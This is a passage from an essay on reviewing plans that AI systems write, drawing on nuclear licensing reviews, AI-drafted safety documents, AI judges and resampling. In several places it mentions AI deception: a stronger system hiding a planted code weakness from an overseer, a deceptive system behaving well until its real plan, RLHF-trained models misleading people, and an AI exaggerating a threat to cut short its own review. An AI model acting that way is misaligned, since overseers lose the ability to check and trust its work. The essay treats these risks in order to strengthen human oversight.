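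*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a stronger AI system as the gap in ability between them grew. It used four games and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about ten of every eleven points. With a gap of that size, the estimated success rate for oversight was 52% in debate but only 10% in a game where the stronger system hid a deliberate weakness in computer code. Of the four games, that one is the closest to looking for a planted error, except that the system planting it was trying not to be caught.

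## What changes when an AI system wrote the plan

People or companies drew up most of the plans described so far. The table compares the main reviews.

| Case | Review time | What reviewers could redo | Flaw caught | Missed or left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Three years, on and off | The calculation, but not the missing measurements | Teller's exaggerated first estimate | Other ways the air might burn |
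| RHIC collider | Two months | Almost any calculation, but no theory could settle whether strange matter is stable | Overconfident wording, which an outsider noticed | Strangelets that decay before they reach a star |
| NuScale's first reactor | 42 months | Selected results | Pure water collecting in the downcomer | Wear on the steam generator tubes |
| Beam weapons | 21 months | Most of the physics | Lasers far weaker than the plan needed | Whether missile defence as a whole could work |
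| SIGMA war game | Four days | The reasoning, but not the enemy's decisions | The assumption that North Vietnam would back down | Whether Hanoi would act as the players did |
| A new drug (standard review) | 12 months | The analysis, but not the trials | Signs of fraud in the Ketek trial | Ketek's harm to the liver |
| Kepler conjecture | Nearly eight years | Any single part, but not the whole | None of importance | A gap in the treatment of certain regions |
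| Riemann hypothesis | One day | Every step, by computer | None, as the proof was correct | Why the proof works |

These times are only roughly comparable. For example, the physicists worked on ignition only now and then, and the drug figure is a target. But the gap between the two proofs shows how much review time depends on the method of checking. Most plans have no certificate that a computer can check, so for them the question is which parts of a review an AI proposer would speed up.

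### Where the time goes

An AI proposer mainly speeds up one part of a review, which is answering the reviewers' questions. The reviewers still have to think of the questions and check the answers. Someone may also have to run physical tests, and someone has to make the decision.

NuScale had 60 days to answer each formal question from the NRC. Suppose one difficult subject went through six rounds of questions, each depending on the previous answer. The answers would take 360 days, or about 12 of the review's 42 months. If an AI had answered each round in a day, the answers would have taken six days, and the review would still have taken about 30 months.

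The actual saving might be smaller, because the staff could work on other subjects while they waited. NuScale also needed some of the 60 days for new engineering, and a faster writer would not have shortened that work.

Dave and colleagues project a bigger saving. They estimate that a review on NuScale's scale would take 21 months if each side used AI for its own drafting, and 15 if the two sides' AI agents also dealt with each other directly. Nobody has tested this on a real application, but the model shows what AI would not speed up. It assumes that the hardest questions go through six rounds, each with 15 days of physics calculations, 7 days of human review and 5 days for passing documents between the organisations:

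6 × (15 + 7 + 5) = 162 days.

The AI drafts each answer in six hours while the calculations run, so a faster AI would save no time. Another 252 hard questions do not depend on one another, but the human experts can review only three a day, so the reviews take 84 days. Doubling the number of experts would save 42 days.

Dave and colleagues also staged a mock review between two AI agents. One acted for the regulator and the other for an applicant whose software monitors a liquid-sodium test loop. They settled two rounds of questions about alarm settings in under two minutes. But when the regulator's agent asked for evidence that the software worked, the applicant's agent replied that the formal test reports were unfinished and that nobody independent had reviewed them. The regulator's agent then drafted a formal question for people to handle.

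Physical tests, like those on NuScale's emergency valves, are harder to speed up. An AI might design a valve that needs fewer tests, but it can't shorten a six-month corrosion test. Companies can sometimes reuse existing results instead. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) describes an October 2026 rule that lets applicants rely on test data from government demonstration reactors. The rule will help most when the new reactor closely resembles one that has already run.

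The decision itself can take months. At Kemmerer, the commissioners granted the permit about three months after the staff finished. Questions can take even longer to emerge. The NRC's advisory committee raised the downcomer problem almost three years into NuScale's review, and instant answers would not have helped before someone thought to ask about it.

AI can also help the reviewers. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, says it is cutting months off nuclear licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). A faster review is an improvement only if it still catches the flaws, and the time saved does not measure that.

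### Safety documents drafted by AI

In early 2026 Everstar's Gordian tool turned the safety analysis of a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. According to the Department of Energy, it produced 208 pages in one day, which would typically take a team of people four to six weeks.

Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert found the AI tool's output "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The tool pointed out information missing from its sources, which could save a reviewer from having to ask for it. But it did not always distinguish a safety limit from a normal operating range. For example, if a boiler normally runs at 150 degrees and becomes unsafe at 200, a manual that lists 200 as normal leaves the operators no safety margin.

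The single day also leaves out a lot of human work. Experts had written the safety documents that Gordian started from and the detailed instructions it followed.

The National Reactor Innovation Center, a federal programme based in Idaho, evaluated a different tool. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had Microsoft software draft one chapter about the same hypothetical reactor and the building that would house it. Nuclear safety analysts judged the chapter an acceptable first draft and estimated that it would save about half the work of writing a chapter by hand.

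The draft contained serious mistakes. It gave the building's leakage limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, nearly double the 5,500 in the design documents. It described a 600-megawatt reactor in a building meant for at most 20 megawatts. It also included emergency cooling and boric acid systems that belong to other kinds of reactor. An official with no engineering training could catch the wrong leakage limit by comparing two documents, but she would need an expert to notice that the draft had left out an accident.

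These mistakes are weak evidence about current AI. The software ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because the government's secure computing service offered nothing newer. When Sinha Roy and colleagues scored one section out of 5, the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks. Even the latter two models are now old. However, the section mostly described buildings and equipment, so a perfect score does not show that a model would have raised the boron problem.

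Neither trial measured how long a regulator would take to review the result. A company that gets its first draft in a day can spend the following weeks correcting it. If it submits the draft straight away, it leaves that work to the reviewers, much as NuScale did by applying with an unfinished design.

### Answers, alternatives and reruns

If an AI had written the plan, the official with the dam could ask it as many questions as she wanted, including very basic ones, and it would never ask for 60 days to answer. But a fluent answer isn't evidence about the rock, so she should ask for things that someone can check, such as which drill sample supports a claim and what measurement would disprove it.

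She could also ask for a design that doesn't rely on the disputed left bank. The company's engineers spent four years on one model and would be reluctant to start again, but an AI can redesign the dam quickly. If the new design costs only slightly more, she no longer has to decide which geologist is right about the clay. If the AI cannot find such a design, she learns how much the dam depends on that bank.

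Human experts remember what they said last week and tend to defend it, but an official can put the same question to several fresh copies of an AI, none of which has seen the others' answers. If three copies give three different heights for the worst flood, at least two of them are wrong. Even if all three agree, they may all be making the same mistake, since they are copies of the same model.

The reviewer could also change the inputs. If she doubles the worst flood in the data and the plan keeps the same spillway, the design probably does not depend on the flood data. Irrelevant changes can also affect the output, though they should not. Sinha Roy and colleagues found that the Microsoft tool's chapter changed with the settings that controlled how it searched its sources. With a loose setting, the tool added features that are plausible for nuclear plants in general but that nobody could trace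 to the documents.

Reruns could also produce a track record, which Goldman considered the best evidence of expertise. The official could give the AI the original data for fifty old dams and compare its forecasts with what happened, whereas an engineer would need a career to build up such a record. But the AI may have read about those dams during its training, and success with them would be weaker evidence about a new type of dam. A deceptive system could also, as Yudkowsky warned, behave well until it wrote the real plan.

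### More to read and less to lose

Modern Power Systems reports that NuScale provided more than two million pages of supporting information for the NRC's audits. At two minutes a page, one person working full time would need about 33 years to read it. A hundred copies of a tool as fast as Gordian could write that much in 96 days.

Companies used to have a reason to keep applications short, because every extra chapter took them weeks of work. If an AI writes the chapters, most of the extra work of a longer application falls to the reviewers, and a flaw becomes harder to find even if nobody meant to hide it. The official can limit the number of pages and reject any plan that she cannot assess from that many pages. She would then reject some sound plans that need more space.

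The AI also can't be punished in the way an engineer can, who may lose her licence or go to prison for knowingly signing a false report on a dam. The law can still preserve much of the incentive to be honest by holding the company that submits the plan liable for everything its AI writes.

Dave and colleagues would require a named person to sign every binding step. A signature is most useful when the signer could have found a mistake. If a company pays one engineer to sign a thousand pages a day, she can't judge the plan any better than the official can, and she has more to lose.

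The companies that build AI may have their own interests. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns of conflicts of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms they expect to power their data centres. If such a company also supplied the AI that wrote or reviewed the safety case, an official would have good reason to get a second opinion elsewhere.

### When AI reviews AI

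An official with too much to read will probably give some of it to another AI. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports how often AI judges accept the same wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. If each judge had independently tossed a coin, the share would have been about 14%.

A bigger panel can therefore be worse than a single judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all flawed plans look convincing, and that each judge independently passes 70% of those and catches all the rest. One judge then passes 35% of flawed plans. A very large panel that decides by majority vote passes almost all the convincing ones, which is nearly 50% of flawed plans.

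Voting also approves some sound plans that a single judge would have rejected by mistake, so the panel may still be worth having. Iyengar works out when the harm outweighs this benefit. With real AI judges, the harm was greater on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

The official could investigate every objection instead of counting votes. If eight judges decide independently and each passes a convincing but flawed plan 70% of the time, all eight will pass it only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). She would have to investigate many more false alarms, and the judges' shared errors would raise the 6%.

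*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for economic theory, in which one AI system attacks another's proofs. It treats each objection as a lead for a person to check, because some objections are mistaken. It also warns that the process would miss a false step that both systems accept, and that surviving one attack does not prove a claim correct.

### Choosing the plan that passes

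Suppose the rock at a site is so poor that no dam would be safe there, and the official's review misses 10% of flawed plans. A company that submits one plan has a 10% chance of approval. If its AI writes 20 plans and the review is equally likely to miss the flaw in each, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The official reviews each plan as carefully as before, and the AI need not intend to deceive her. The company only has to keep the plan that passes and discard the other 19. If all 20 plans had the same flaw, and the review either always caught it or always missed it, the chance would stay at 10%. For real variants, the chance would probably fall in between.

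*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this effect in computer programs. AI models wrote many programs for each task, and the researchers ran a much more thorough set of tests on those that passed a standard set. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by a strong one, however many times they tried. When the researchers counted a faulty program as a loss, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero.

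Iyengar gives a formula for the limit. Let p be the share of the AI's plans that are sound, t the chance that a sound plan passes and f the chance that a flawed one passes. Then

share of passing plans that are sound = tp ÷ (tp + f(1 − p)).

More attempts make it more likely that one of the AI's plans passes review, but they don't change the probability that a plan that passes is sound. That probability depends on the review's error rates and the share of the AI's plans that are sound. If the review passes every sound plan and 10% of flawed ones, and 80% of the AI's plans are sound, then 98% of those that pass are sound. If the problem is so hard that only 5% of the AI's plans are sound, then 34% of those that pass are sound.

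Checking one plan repeatedly is different from producing the plan repeatedly. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that if N checks on the same answer are independent and each is right well over half the time, their majority verdict is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), or about 0.6% for 91 checks. The paper also points out that repeated agreement between AI judges does not establish either condition.

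If the official relies on an AI model that anyone can use, the company can test all 20 plans on its own copy and submit the one that does best, so she might never see the other 19. Limiting each company to one application would not prevent this. She could keep some of her checks secret, change them from time to time, and require the company to disclose how many versions it tried. Under a similar rule, drug companies have to choose their measure of success before a trial.

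Training can select for approval on a much larger scale, as Wen and colleagues found when people rewarded the answers they approved of. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also reports a test that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure. An official choosing the more convincing of two models could therefore have picked the less accurate one.

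Human proposers also favour plans they expect to win approval, but a consultant who needs six weeks to write each version cannot try many.

### Plans that are hard to follow

Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that the more creative an AI's military strategy is, the harder commanders will find it to understand. They compare such a strategy to Ulysses Grant's 1863 plan to take Vicksburg by leaving his supply lines behind and attacking from the rear. William Sherman, one of his generals, expected disaster, but the plan worked. They also cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. Asking the AI to explain itself may not help, because it could give a comforting explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

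If they are right, a reviewer who approves only what she understands will reject the best plans. But Sherman understood Grant's plan. He knew where the army would go and what it would leave behind, and he thought it would fail. A reviewer can argue with a surprising plan only if she can follow at least some of it.

AlphaGo could also test its ideas in huge numbers of practice games under fixed rules, and no war simulator is nearly as reliable as those games. Both examples were also successes, and people don't cite baffling plans that failed as evidence of genius.

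Hill and Blair propose checking a plan by giving the same problem to several independently developed AI systems. Artillery crews similarly compare separately calculated firing data before they shoot. If the systems agree, the plan goes to the commander, and if they disagree, people investigate why. This is a sensible way to catch random errors, but Iyengar's judges show how often AI systems can be wrong together. Gunners can also correct their aim after seeing where the first shell lands, while the AI systems' plans are compared only with one another.

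The official has another option, which is to ask for a different plan. She can tell the AI to find the best one that she can check, that specialists can review in separate parts, or that she can undo if it goes wrong. Such a plan will often perform worse. Suppose the AI's favourite dam would earn $10 million a year more than the best one she can check, and a collapse would cost $5 billion. The favourite is worth choosing only if it adds less than

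10 million ÷ 5 billion = 0.2%

to the yearly chance of collapse. Since she cannot check the design, she has little basis for believing that it meets this condition, and she should usually take the cheaper loss. For a plan to schedule the office's holidays, the same reasoning would favour the AI's first choice.

Nobody has measured how much such demands generally reduce performance. The loss can be small, as when Anthropic's staff and Claude shortened the machine-checked Riemann proof by more than 99% in five days. It may be large in war, because a plan that one side's staff can easily follow may also be easy for the enemy to predict.

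Each demand also has a weakness. Splitting a plan between specialists can hide a flaw that spans their fields, as it did with NuScale's boron. Reversing a plan requires early warning of failure. The official could let the reservoir rise ten metres and wait two weeks, but if the rock creeps for three years before it slips, she will learn very little from two quiet weeks.

### One attempt, or a rival's deadline

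Some plans cannot be tested on a smaller scale. Reviewers can then ask for a bounding argument, like the one physicists used to rule out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere, even if they do not trust the plan's author. But an AI that understood the physics better than its reviewers could leave out a process they had never heard of.

The reviewers should therefore search for missing processes themselves and test whatever parts they can, as the Oak Ridge physicists later did. If they can neither limit the danger nor test the parts, asking the AI more questions will not make up for that, and they have to compare the risk of the plan with the risk of doing without it. Refusing a dam usually means a few more years without the water, which is a fairly small loss.

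Refusing a plan can do far more harm when a rival is about to act. Hill and Blair describe a commander who must either carry out an AI's plan without understanding it or risk losing to an enemy who trusts his own AI. They cite a 2024 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in which leaders in a simulated crisis over Taiwan slowed down to question the AI's advice.

Even under such pressure, some review is usually worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has a 20% chance of a fatal flaw. Each day of review cuts the remaining risk by a quarter but adds two percentage points to the chance that the enemy strikes first. The first four days lower the risk of a flaw by 5, 3.8, 2.8 and 2.1 points. A fifth day would lower it by only 1.6 points, less than the two points added by the delay, so the commander should act after four.

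That answer depends on the commander's estimate of the rival, which may be wrong. Fear of a German bomb drove the early work on the American one, but Germany had surrendered more than two months before the Trinity test. Team B overstated the threat behind the Soviet missile programme. The commander should get the estimate of how soon the enemy will strike from someone other than the AI that wrote the plan, because that AI can shorten its own review by exaggerating the threat.

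He can also do much of the work before a crisis. His staff can test the AI in exercises, decide which kinds of plan need which checks, and measure how often those checks miss planted flaws. They could then spend the four days on the details of the plan.
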